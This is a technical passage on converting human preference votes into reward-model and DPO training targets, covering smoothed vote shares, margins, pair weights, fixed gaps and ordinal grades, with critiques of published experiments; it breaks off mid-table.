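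The distribution is symmetric because neither answer has an advantage before the vote. At c = 1, all values of θ are equally likely, and larger values of c concentrate θ around one half. If each voter independently prefers the first answer with probability θ, the likelihood of the observed votes is proportional to θ^v1 (1 − θ)^v2. Multiplying the two gives

θ^(v1+c−1) (1 − θ)^(v2+c−1),

which is a Beta(v1 + c, v2 + c) distribution. Its mean is the smoothed vote share, (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c). Among all single-number estimates, the mean has the lowest expected squared error under these assumptions. Cho and colleagues considered drawing a new θ from the distribution at every training step, but chose the mean to keep training stable.

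The implied gap has a simple form, log((v1 + c) / (v2 + c)). For three of the pairs in the cheesecake thread, c = 1 gives:

| Pair | Points | Vote share | Smoothed share | Implied gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–D | 101:9 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 2.32 |
| C–D | 14:9 | 0.609 | 0.600 | 0.41 |
| B–C | 15:14 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.06 |

The targets now match the impression that A is far ahead and the rest are close to one another. Almost all of the improvement over hard labels comes from using vote shares, because the imaginary votes change each target by less than 0.01.

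On a forum, a comment has the same number of points in every pair, so the gap is the difference between two logarithms. The reward model can match the targets for all six pairs of the thread exactly if it scores each answer as log(points + 1) plus any constant. With a constant of zero, the scores are 4.62 for A, 2.77 for B, 2.71 for C and 2.30 for D. Apart from rounding and a constant factor, this is the logarithmic score that Askell and colleagues gave to StackExchange answers. They used it only to decide which answer won, whereas here it also determines how far apart the two scores should be.

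Smoothing does not fully account for the number of votes. A vote of 3:2 gives a smoothed share of 0.571 and a gap of 0.29, while a vote of 60:40 gives 0.598 and 0.40. Under the same assumptions, the chance that most people actually prefer the losing answer is 34 percent for the 3:2 vote but only about 2 percent for the 60:40 vote. The loss uses only the mean of the distribution, which reflects little of this difference, so a developer who wants well-measured pairs to have more influence must also weight the pairs.

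The right value of c depends on how divided people are. If true preferences follow Beta(c, c) across pairs, two random voters agree on a pair with probability (c + 1) / (2c + 1). An agreement rate of a therefore implies

c = (1 − a) / (2a − 1).

OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6 percent of the time, which gives a c of about 0.6. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, agreement ranged from 65 to 85 percent, which gives a c of 1.2 to 0.2. So c = 1 is a reasonable default for paid annotators, though perhaps slightly too cautious. A small sample of repeated votes is enough to check it.

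### When each pair has only a few votes

Smoothing works well for a pair on its own, but a reward model combines many pairs, and then the imaginary votes add up. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar pairs with one vote each, and 90 percent of people prefer the first answer. About 900 pairs get a target of 2/3 and 100 pairs get a target of 1/3, so the average is

0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63.

The model learns a gap of 0.55 when the true gap is 2.20. It has 1,000 real votes to learn from, but the developer has mixed in 2,000 imaginary ones. Collecting a million pairs doesn't help, because the imaginary votes grow at the same rate. Only more votes per pair reduce the bias:

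| Votes per pair | Average smoothed share at c = 1 | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| True value | 0.900 | 2.20 |

The plain vote share does not have this bias, because its average is the true probability for any number of votes. In the simplest case, a single vote is used as a hard label. If 90 percent of these labels favour the first answer, the model learns a probability of 0.9 for that answer.

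When each pair has only one vote, smoothing gives every winner the same target, so it is identical to constant label smoothing. All gaps shrink, but their order stays the same. Smoothing causes a worse problem in datasets where some pairs have one vote and others have 100, because two equally clear comparisons get very different gaps. The network may then learn to associate small gaps with whatever kind of prompt gets few votes.

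Smoothing keeps the gap from growing without limit when the network can memorize individual pairs, for example over several passes through the data, but it reduces accuracy when the network averages over many pairs. A developer who has many single votes and makes one pass through the data therefore has little reason to smooth them.

### Forum scores are not votes between two answers

The derivation assumes that each voter compared the two answers and chose one. Cho and colleagues use SHP's scores directly as v1 and v2, but Reddit readers vote on each comment separately, so the derivation doesn't establish what the share measures for these scores.

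Take the simplest case, in which the same number of readers, N, see both comments, and nobody downvotes. Readers upvote the first comment at a rate a1 and the second at a rate a2. If upvotes arrive independently, the two counts follow Poisson distributions with means N × a1 and N × a2. Given the total number of upvotes, the number for the first comment then follows a binomial distribution with probability

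a1 / (a1 + a2).

The binomial likelihood in the derivation is therefore still correct, but θ is now the first comment's share of the total approval rate. The target gap is log(a1 / a2), where a1 and a2 are the approval rates of the first and second comments.

Vote shares can favor a different answer than a direct comparison would. If 20 percent of readers upvote a joke and 10 percent upvote a plain, correct answer, the joke's vote share is 2/3. But if the 80 percent who didn't upvote the joke would all choose the correct answer over it, the joke would lose a direct vote by 20 to 80. Cho and colleagues point to something similar in the thread with 6,018 points, where the comment with 21 points is engaging and outscores the one with 9, though it doesn't clearly answer the question.

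If the two comments had different numbers of readers, N1 and N2, the gap becomes

log(a1 / a2) + log(N1 / N2).

Under SHP's timing rule, the winner usually had fewer readers, so the second term is usually negative. For example, a winner with four times the loser's approval rate but half as many readers gets only twice as many upvotes. The vote share therefore usually understates the winner's lead in approval rate.

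Downvotes and herding also make scores noisier than the formula assumes. If upvotes and downvotes vary independently, a score of 101 has a standard deviation of about 10 when it comes from 100 upvotes alone, and about 26 when it comes from 400 upvotes and 300 downvotes. Every Reddit comment starts with one point, so setting c = 1 on SHP adds a second imaginary vote to each side.

### What vote-based targets did for language models

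Cho and colleagues tested the smoothed share by putting it into the DPO loss. They call the general approach vote-based preference optimization (VPO) and this version VDPO. A second version, VIPO, uses the share to set a fixed gap. They trained two language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, on SHP for one pass, with c = 1 and at most five pairs per post. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers with those it gave before preference training, on 360 prompts from SHP and 805 from AlpacaFarm, a separate set of instructions.

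Cho and colleagues also trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, which contains no votes. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and they converted each rating into 2^rating votes, so an answer rated 8 gets 256 votes and an answer rated 7 gets 128. With numbers this large, the imaginary votes hardly matter, and the gap is close to 0.69 times the difference in ratings. One extra rating point always means odds of about 2 to 1, and three points mean 8 to 1. With base 3, one point would mean 3 to 1. The base sets how much a rating point is worth, and it has to be chosen because it can't be determined from the ratings.

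The win rates, in percent, were:

| Model and training data | Test prompts | DPO | VDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B, SHP | SHP | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SHP | AlpacaFarm | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, SHP | SHP | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, SHP | AlpacaFarm | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 50.1 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 1.9 |
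| Pythia 2.8B, UltraFeedback | AlpacaFarm | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 1.5 |

VDPO is ahead in every row, but only the two gains for LLaMA and the one on UltraFeedback's own prompts are clearly larger than the errors. The gains for Pythia trained on SHP are well within the errors. The 3-point gain on AlpacaFarm after training on UltraFeedback is also weak evidence, at about 1.4 times the combined error of the two win rates. The UltraFeedback prompts came from the training set, so that row doesn't show how well the gain carries over to new prompts.

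VDPO's gains over DPO on LLaMA are large mainly because DPO failed. Its answers lost to those of the model before DPO training, by a wide margin on AlpacaFarm. A version of DPO that ignored the votes and gave every winner a target of 0.7 reached 48.4 percent on SHP and 52.1 percent on AlpacaFarm, which closed most of the gap between DPO and VDPO. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a finite target, with the votes adding about 3 points, which is again not much more than the error.

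A test of different values of c raises further doubts. With Pythia trained on SHP, VDPO's win rate on AlpacaFarm was 49.1 percent at c = 0.3, 57.1 at c = 1, 53.1 at c = 10, 48.3 at c = 30 and 50.5 at c = 100. Cho and colleagues conclude that c = 1 is best. But c = 0.3 and c = 1 produce almost the same targets on SHP. For a 101:9 vote split the targets are 0.916 and 0.911, and even for 3:2 they are 0.589 and 0.571. It's hard to see how such a small change could raise the win rate by 8 points. Results probably vary a lot between training runs, and the reported errors probably don't include that variation, since they are about as large as one would expect from the limited number of prompts. If so, the small gains for Pythia could easily be due to chance.

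Answer length is more convincing evidence that the model responds to the targets. In SHP, preferred answers with a large lead in votes are longer on average than those with a small lead, while in UltraFeedback they are much shorter. VDPO's answers followed the same pattern, getting longer on SHP and shorter on UltraFeedback, where they were about half as long as DPO's. DPO's answers on UltraFeedback were 2.7 times the average length of even the small-lead preferred answers, and some contained repetition.

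### Geometric averaging

With the usual loss, a soft label trains the model to reproduce the vote share. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this can be the wrong goal for DPO, because a model that predicts preferences accurately doesn't necessarily write the best answers. It proposes using the vote share differently.

The method replaces the probability of the winning answer, π(y1), with the weighted geometric average π(y1)^p × π(y2)^(1−p), and swaps the exponents for the loser. It does this for both the model in training and its frozen copy. After taking logarithms, most terms combine, and the loss becomes

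−log σ((2p − 1) Δ).

At p = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At p = 0.5, the factor 2p − 1 is zero and the pair has no effect. To see what happens in between, compare the gradients with respect to Δ:

| Loss | Gradient | At Δ = 0 and p = 0.6 | At Δ = 0.41 and p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft label | σ(Δ) − p | −0.1 | 0 |
| Geometric averaging | −(2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)Δ)) | −0.1 | −0.096 |

Both losses initially push the scores apart with equal strength. The soft-label loss stops pushing once the prediction reaches 60 percent, whereas geometric averaging continues with nearly the same strength. Its target gap is infinite for every p above one half, so p controls how quickly the gap grows and acts more like a weight on the pair than a probability target. When the vote is tied, a soft label of 0.5 pulls unequal scores together, while geometric averaging leaves them unchanged.

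The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, and soft labels from its larger relative PaLM 2-L, which read both answers and assigned a probability to each being better. No people voted. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, comparing each trained model's answers with reference answers. On four of the datasets, the win rates against answers by PaLM 2-L were:

| Dataset | DPO with hard labels | DPO with soft labels | Geometric averaging |
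| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Geometric averaging won on all four, and soft labels did worse than hard labels on three. The gap was largest on the plans, where many labels showed only moderate confidence. Against GPT-4's plans, soft labels won 35.7 percent of comparisons, hard labels 66.2 percent and geometric averaging 72.4 percent. Yet the model trained with soft labels was the best on average at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Hard-label DPO predicted 94.0 percent of these preferences correctly when the pairs resembled its training data, but only 61.6 percent when GPT-4 had written one of the plans.

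A small simulation in the same paper suggests a reason. There are 100 actions, the reward rises steadily from the first to the last, and the training data has two peaks, one in the low-reward region. The soft-label loss recovers the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still peaks highest in the low-reward region, because the reward differences are too small to outweigh how common those actions are in the data. Hard labels and geometric averaging exaggerate the differences and move the peak to actions with higher reward.

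This problem comes from DPO more than from soft labels. In DPO, the language model's output probabilities have to both predict preferences and determine what the model writes. A developer with a separate reward model can fit it accurately to the vote shares and then choose how strongly to optimize the language model for the reward.

The results still seem to contradict those of Cho and colleagues, since VDPO is also DPO with soft labels and it beat hard labels. The difference is probably due to how well hard-label DPO worked in each case. It ruined LLaMA's answers in the VPO experiments, so almost anything that limited the training helped. With PaLM 2-XS, it improved the starting model on all four datasets, so limiting the training had less benefit. The soft labels also came from different sources, since VDPO used a forum's scores and the PaLM 2-XS experiments used a language model's probabilities.

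### Soft labels or sampled votes

A developer can also keep the vote share as the target without putting it into the loss, by drawing a new hard label for each pair every time the pair comes up. If the label y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the gradient is σ(Δ) − y. Its average is σ(Δ) − p, which is the gradient for the soft label. Sampling adds noise with variance p(1 − p), which is largest for evenly split pairs and zero for unanimous ones.

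Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether this noise matters. They trained a small image classifier for 200 passes on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 pictures labelled by many people. Besides soft labels and random sampling, they tried cycling through the recorded votes in a fixed order, one vote per pass. They measured the cross-entropy (lower is better) between the people's labels and the model's predictions on held-out images.

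With all the votes available, soft labels reached 0.510 and sampled labels 0.505, a difference well within the spread between runs. Majority labels were far worse at 0.728, although their accuracy was only about one point lower. With fewer votes per image, the hard labels did better:

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Sampled labels | Cycled votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
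| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

A plausible explanation is that a share from five votes is inaccurate, and the network can fit that error precisely when the soft label is fixed, but less easily when labels change. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found larger improvements on images where the few votes misrepresented the full distribution, which supports this explanation. But each setting had only five training runs, and none of the differences remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance clearly affected the results.

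Reward models may not get this advantage, because it depends on seeing each example many times. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled label for 5 passes before drawing a new one, the cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.546, and with 50 passes it rose to 0.669. Reward models often train for a single pass. Each pair then gets one draw, so training uses only one of the five votes the developer paid for. The average over many pairs is still correct, but with a single pass the soft label is the easier way to use all the votes.

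## Using vote gaps as margins, weights or fixed gaps

A soft label turns the votes into a probability, which determines the target for the reward gap. A developer can also use the size of the win more directly, to set a margin (an extra lead for the winner), a pair weight (how much the pair counts in training), or a fixed gap (the exact difference the two scores should have). Where annotators gave grades such as "slightly better", the size of the gap for each grade can also be learned during training.

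### A margin pushes the gap without setting it

The margin loss subtracts a number m from the reward gap before applying the logistic function:

L = −log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a constant m as a common extension "to ensure a minimum gap" between the two scores. The derivative shows that it doesn't ensure one:

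dL/dΔ = σ(Δ − m) − 1 = −σ(m − Δ).

This gradient is negative for every finite score gap, so the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of m. When the winner's lead reaches m, the gradient is −0.5, the same as for an ordinary hard label when the scores are equal, because the margin loss is the hard-label loss shifted right by m. By contrast, the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), has zero gradient once the lead exceeds m.

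What the margin changes is how hard each pair pushes the scores apart:

| Current gap | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (the "winner" is behind) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

When the model scores both answers equally, a margin of 3 almost doubles the push, from 0.50 to 0.95. If the annotator clicked on the wrong answer, this stronger push is in the wrong direction. The margin increases the push by the largest factor for pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap. At a gap of 3, it makes the push ten times as strong.

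*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses the margin under the heading of regularization, although a margin pushes a model toward more extreme outputs and regularization usually refers to preventing them.

### Margins on split votes

The gap becomes finite when votes conflict, but the margin then distorts it. Suppose a share p of voters prefers the first answer, every vote has its own row, and each row gives the margin to whichever answer won that vote. The average loss is

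−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m),

and its derivative is zero when

p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ).

Writing x for e^Δ turns this into a quadratic equation,

(1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)e^m x − p = 0,

whose positive root gives the learned gap. For m = 0, the root is p / (1 − p), as it should be. For larger margins, the gaps are:

| Vote split | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
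| 50:50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 70:30 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 90:10 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With m = 1, the model scores a 70:30 pair as if 81 percent of people preferred the first answer, and with m = 3 as if 96 percent did. The margin inflates the score gap by the largest factor when votes are close. Near an even split, it multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m) / 2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3.

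A constant margin doesn't change the order of the answers, so it does little harm if the developer only wants to pick the best of several. It matters in reinforcement learning for the same reason that the inflation from majority labels does.

Margins that vary with the strength of the preference can also do something useful. Suppose half the annotators call answer A "significantly better" and the other half call answer B "slightly better", with margins of 3 and 1. A hard label would leave the two scores equal. With the margins, the equation for the minimum gives

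Δ = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

in favour of A. Strong feelings on one side can therefore break a tie, and the amount is always half the difference between the two margins. Whether a developer wants this is another matter, since some annotators simply use strong words more often.

### Turning vote counts into margins

Votes have to be converted into a value of m, and the choice of formula matters more than it may seem. Three candidates are the difference in votes, the logarithm of their ratio, and the lead in vote share, 2p − 1. For the last two, it makes sense to add one imaginary vote to each side, as with the smoothed vote share. The table gives m for three pairs from the cheesecake thread, with the push at equal scores in brackets:

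| Source of m | 101:9 | 14:9 | 15:14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in votes | 92 (1.00) | 5 (0.99) | 1 (0.73) |
| Log ratio | 2.32 (0.91) | 0.41 (0.60) | 0.06 (0.52) |
| Lead in vote share | 0.82 (0.69) | 0.20 (0.55) | 0.03 (0.51) |

The raw vote difference is a poor choice of margin for forum data because it grows with the number of readers. A vote of 1,010 to 90 would get a margin of 920, while a vote of 101 to 9, with the same proportions, would get 92. In the SHP thread where comments have 6,018 and 21 points, the margin would be 5,997. The loss would push the two rewards apart at nearly full strength until their gap came within a few points of that margin. No useful reward model would produce a gap that large, so the push would stay nearly as strong throughout training.

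The log ratio avoids this problem. It equals the soft label's target gap, so the initial push equals the smoothed vote share, which is 0.91 for A–D. The lead in vote share is the most conservative of the three and can never exceed 1.

Even so, none of the three margins solves the problem with B and C, whose 15 and 14 votes are almost no evidence of which is better. With the log ratio, the push from A–D is initially only 1.8 times that from B–C, compared with about 25 times with a soft label. A margin adds to the full push of a hard label, so it can strengthen the push on clear pairs but can't weaken it on close ones. Later in training, once both score gaps have reached 2, the push from A–D is 4.6 times that from B–C, but by then the model has already exaggerated the difference between B and C.

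### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 graded how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta's team turned the grades into margins by hand. In an ablation for the helpfulness reward model, *Llama 2* compares two scales with training without a margin. The small scale runs from 1 for "significantly better" through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The large scale uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy on the held-out helpfulness pairs, in percent, was:

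| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Accuracy improves most on the pairs with the strongest preference, by 1.6 points with the large margin. Meta's team considers these pairs the most important for improving the chat model. Average accuracy barely changes, though, and tripling the margins doesn't raise it further. Pairs with the lowest grade have a margin of 0 on both scales, so the changes in their accuracy must come from training on the other pairs or from chance. The ablation has no error estimates. With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy would be about half a point, but the differences between models are more reliable than that because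 the models are compared on the same pairs.

The margins had a clearer effect on the scores, which became more extreme and split into two clusters, especially with the large margins. This is to be expected from a loss that keeps pushing on pairs that are already far apart. Meta's team warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes. Before reinforcement learning, the team rescaled the rewards to a standard mean and spread, which corrects a general inflation of the scores but leaves the two clusters in place. If most of the spread lies between the clusters, the differences among good answers, which a fairly good chat model still has to learn from, become small by comparison.

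Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Meta still filtered out pairs with similar answers, which removes many of the pairs where a hard label most exaggerates the preference.

This is probably because more data makes the margin redundant. With few pairs, the model can't yet learn from the labels alone that some wins are larger than others, so the margin adds information. With many pairs, the model can learn this from how consistently similar answers win. If one kind of answer wins 95 percent of the time, hard labels already produce a reward gap of about 3. Also, as Meta improved the Llama 2 chat model, annotators chose "negligibly better / unsure" more and more often, and the margin has no effect on those pairs.

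### Margins without human grades

Most preference datasets record only the winner, so some researchers have estimated margins by other means. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-step scale much like Meta's. Margins based on these grades raised the reward model's accuracy from 60.8 to 61.7 percent on the ordinary test set, and from 64.3 to 65.6 percent on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded.

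Qin and colleagues' main method does not use grades. For each batch of 128 pairs, it calculates the average reward gap μ under the current model. Pairs with a gap below μ get μ as their margin, and the rest get the ordinary loss. They trained five models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters on each of six datasets, and accuracy rose in all 30 cases. The median gain was about 0.7 percentage points. On SHP, the smallest model improved from 68.3 to 69.5 percent and the largest from 72.4 to 72.6 percent. The one large gain was for the smallest model on Anthropic's data, from 58.9 to 65.2 percent.

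The consistency is impressive, but the margin contains no information about how much people preferred the winner, and it often gives the extra push to the wrong pairs. Suppose a reward model had learned gaps that match the votes in the cheesecake thread, 2.32 for A–D and 0.06 for B–C, and the batch average were 1. B–C would then get a margin and push with a strength of 0.72, while A–D would get no margin and push with only 0.09. The method would undo the differences that the votes support. It also strengthens the push from mislabelled pairs, which tend to have gaps below the average. At a gap of −1, for example, the push rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Qin and colleagues expect margins to reduce the effect of noisy labels, but it's hard to see how this one could.

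Instead, the method probably improves accuracy by concentrating training on pairs that the model gets wrong or only just gets right, which can help in a single pass through the data. Raising the low gaps also raises μ and therefore the next margins, so the process has no natural end. Qin and colleagues also tested the models by using them to choose the best of up to 256 answers. They avoided reinforcement learning because of its instability, so the experiments don't show whether the larger gaps would cause trouble there.

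Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated disagreement instead. They asked Llama 3 70B ten times which of two answers was better, with enough randomness in its output to imitate a group of annotators. If k of the n judgments favour one answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2),

so a 10:0 result gives 1, a 7:3 result 0.4 and a 5:5 result 0. This is the lead in vote share, applied to synthetic votes.

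Because the formula takes the absolute value, it ignores which answer the human annotator chose. If the annotator preferred A but all ten synthetic judgments favour B, the margin is 1, and training pushes A above B harder than it would without the synthetic votes. If a developer kept the sign, a unanimous synthetic vote against the label would give a margin of −1, and the initial push would fall from 0.50 to 0.27 instead of rising to 0.73.

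For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On 100 pairs from the same sources as the training data, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.73 to 0.75. On 50 pairs from new sources, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The average error of the predicted share fell from 0.22 to 0.20 on the 100 pairs and from 0.27 to 0.24 on the 50 pairs. The test sets are small, and with 50 pairs the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.38 runs from about 0.11 to 0.59.

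Some of the improvement may also come from training differences other than the margin. The baseline was a published reward model from the Open Assistant project, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own version on the same data and chose its learning rate from several candidates. They acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can represent disagreement among people. Ten samples from one model measure how uncertain that model's output is, which may have little to do with how divided a population is.

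### Weighting pairs

A pair weight w multiplies the ordinary loss, so the gradient becomes

w(σ(Δ) − p).

Weighting a pair's loss does not change its target gap, which is still log(p / (1 − p)) with a soft label and infinite with a hard label. A whole-number weight w has the same effect as repeating the pair w times, as with one row per vote. Only the ratios between weights matter much in practice, because common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a factor shared by all pairs.

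*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighting scheme for graded preferences, proposed for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A weight of 3 is easier to interpret than a margin of 3, because it treats one strong preference as if three people had voted the same way.

On split votes, a weight is also better behaved. If 70 percent of annotators choose A, 30 percent choose B and all of them give the same grade, the weights cancel and the gap is 0.85, as it should be. If the grades differ, A's supporters have a weight of w1 and B's a weight of w2, and the gap is

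Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(w1 / w2).

In the earlier example, half the annotators called A "significantly better" and half called B "slightly better". Weights of 3 and 1 give a gap of log 3 = 1.10, close to the gap of 1 that the margins give.

Weights push the scores of two answers apart harder early in training, but margins push harder later. When the scores are equal, a weight of 3 pushes with a strength of 1.5 and a margin of 3 with 0.95. The margin becomes stronger once the score gap passes about 0.85, and at a gap of 3 it pushes with 0.50 against the weight's 0.14. Because margins keep widening the gap for strong preferences after weights have mostly stopped, weights should cause less of the clustering that Meta saw.

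Vote counts can also supply the weights, with the same caution about raw differences. The six pairs in the cheesecake thread have vote differences of 92, 87, 86, 6, 5 and 1. If these are the weights, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is about 3.3, so the six pairs carry roughly as much information as 3.3 equally weighted pairs. The imbalance would be far worse across threads, because the pair with 6,018 and 21 points would outweigh thousands of others.

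The lead in vote share works better. With a weight of 2p − 1 and a hard label, the gradient at equal scores is

−0.5(2p − 1) = −(p − 0.5),

which is exactly the gradient of the soft label. Training therefore starts out the same, and B–C gets the weak push it deserves. The difference is that the soft label stops at the target and the weighted hard label doesn't. For the 14:9 pair, the soft label stops pushing at a gap of 0.41, where the weighted loss still pushes with 80 percent of its initial strength (0.08, compared with 0.10 at equal scores). 

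### Fixed gaps

A fixed-gap loss replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

L = (Δ − t)².

The gradient, 2(Δ − t), changes sign at the target t, so even a single unanimous pair has a finite minimum. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, uses t = 1/(2β) for every pair. VIPO, the second method of Cho and colleagues, scales this by the votes:

t = (2p − 1) / (2β),

where p is the smoothed vote share. The formula comes from adding two squared errors, one asking for a gap of p/β in favour of the first answer and the other for a gap of (1 − p)/β in favour of the second. The sum is smallest halfway between p/β and −(1 − p)/β, which is the target above.

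A developer should check what Δ stands for before copying this formula. Cho and colleagues define the reward as β log(π / π_ref), which includes β, and don't redefine it for VIPO. In the original IPO, the squared error applies to the difference in log(π / π_ref), without the factor β. With β = 0.1 and a unanimous vote, the target for this difference is 5 in the original version but 50 in the formula as printed in VPO. Compared with the frozen copy, the first target multiplies the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 150, and the second multiplies it by e^50. Both are possible for texts of several hundred tokens, but they require very different amounts of training.

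A separate reward model has no β, so the developer can simply choose the largest gap G and set t = (2p − 1)G. For the three cheesecake pairs, the targets are:

| Target | 101:9 | 14:9 | 15:14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label, with or without a margin or weight | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Soft label | 2.32 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Fixed gap, G = 5 (β = 0.1) | 4.11 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Fixed gap, G = 2 (β = 0.25) | 1.64 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

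With G = 2, the fixed gap is almost the same as the soft label's gap for close votes, because log(p / (1 − p)) is approximately 2(2p − 1) near an even split. The fixed gap is smaller for clear votes.

Fixed gaps work well with single votes. If each vote has its own row with a target of G or −G, the squared error is smallest when the predicted gap equals the average target. For a 70:30 split, that average is 0.7G − 0.3G = 0.4G, and for a vote share of p it is (2p − 1)G. A dataset with one vote per pair therefore leads to the same gaps as one with known vote shares, as long as the network is trained on enough similar pairs.

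With fixed gaps, the targets no longer add up consistently. Under Bradley-Terry, two successive 3:1 preferences combine to 9:1. With fixed gaps, each 3:1 preference is worth 0.5G, so two of them add up to G, the gap for a unanimous vote, and three exceed it. In the cheesecake thread, no set of four scores can match all six targets. With G = 5, the best compromise has a gap of 4.43 for A–D instead of 4.11, and 0.85 for C–D instead of 1.00. Soft labels can match all six pairs exactly. Fixed gaps also require calculating the predicted share as (1 + Δ/G) / 2, because σ(Δ) no longer represents it.

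Squared error is also highly sensitive to wrong labels. The gradient of a logistic loss with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in size, but the gradient of the squared error grows in proportion to the distance from the target. If a wrong label sets the target gap at 5 and the current gap is −2, the squared error's gradient is −14.

The win rates of IPO and VIPO against the model before preference training, in percent, show little benefit from the votes:

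| Model and training data | Test prompts | IPO | VIPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B, SHP | SHP | 50.9 ± 2.1 | 54.8 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SHP | AlpacaFarm | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 56.5 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, SHP | SHP | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 49.6 ± 2.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, SHP | AlpacaFarm | 51.9 ± 1.6 | 51.7 ± 1.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.7 ± 1.8 | 54.3 ± 1.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B, UltraFeedback | AlpacaFarm | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 51.9 ± 1.5 |

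Only the first difference stands out, at 1.3 times the combined error. Correcting for answer length increases VIPO's lead for LLaMA on SHP prompts to 5 points, so the votes may have helped more there than the table shows. For LLaMA on AlpacaFarm, plain IPO reached 51.9 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for DPO, so, as with VDPO, a finite target seems to matter more than adjusting that target to the votes.

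Other methods that train language models directly also use reward differences as targets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions REBEL, which fits reward differences by regression, and Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which uses a reward model's scores in a DPO-style loss.

### Learning the size of each grade

Margins, weights and fixed gaps all need a number for each grade, but nobody knows in advance whether "significantly better" is three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that existing methods set these values by hand and have no model of how people choose a grade. They make the same objection to soft labels such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The objection is fair for probabilities set by hand, but it doesn't apply to observed vote shares, because Bradley-Terry models how people choose between answers.

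Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Suppose an annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise with a logistic distribution, and picks a grade according to where the result falls on a line. Thresholds divide the line into intervals, one for each grade. If a grade covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ),

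and the loss is the negative logarithm of this. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. The model is called an ordered logit.

As an illustration, take seven grades with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator sees no difference. Above that come "slightly better", "better" and, from 3 upwards, "significantly better", with the same grades in reverse below −0.5. For a true gap of 1, the model predicts these grades for the first answer:

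| Grade | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 12% |
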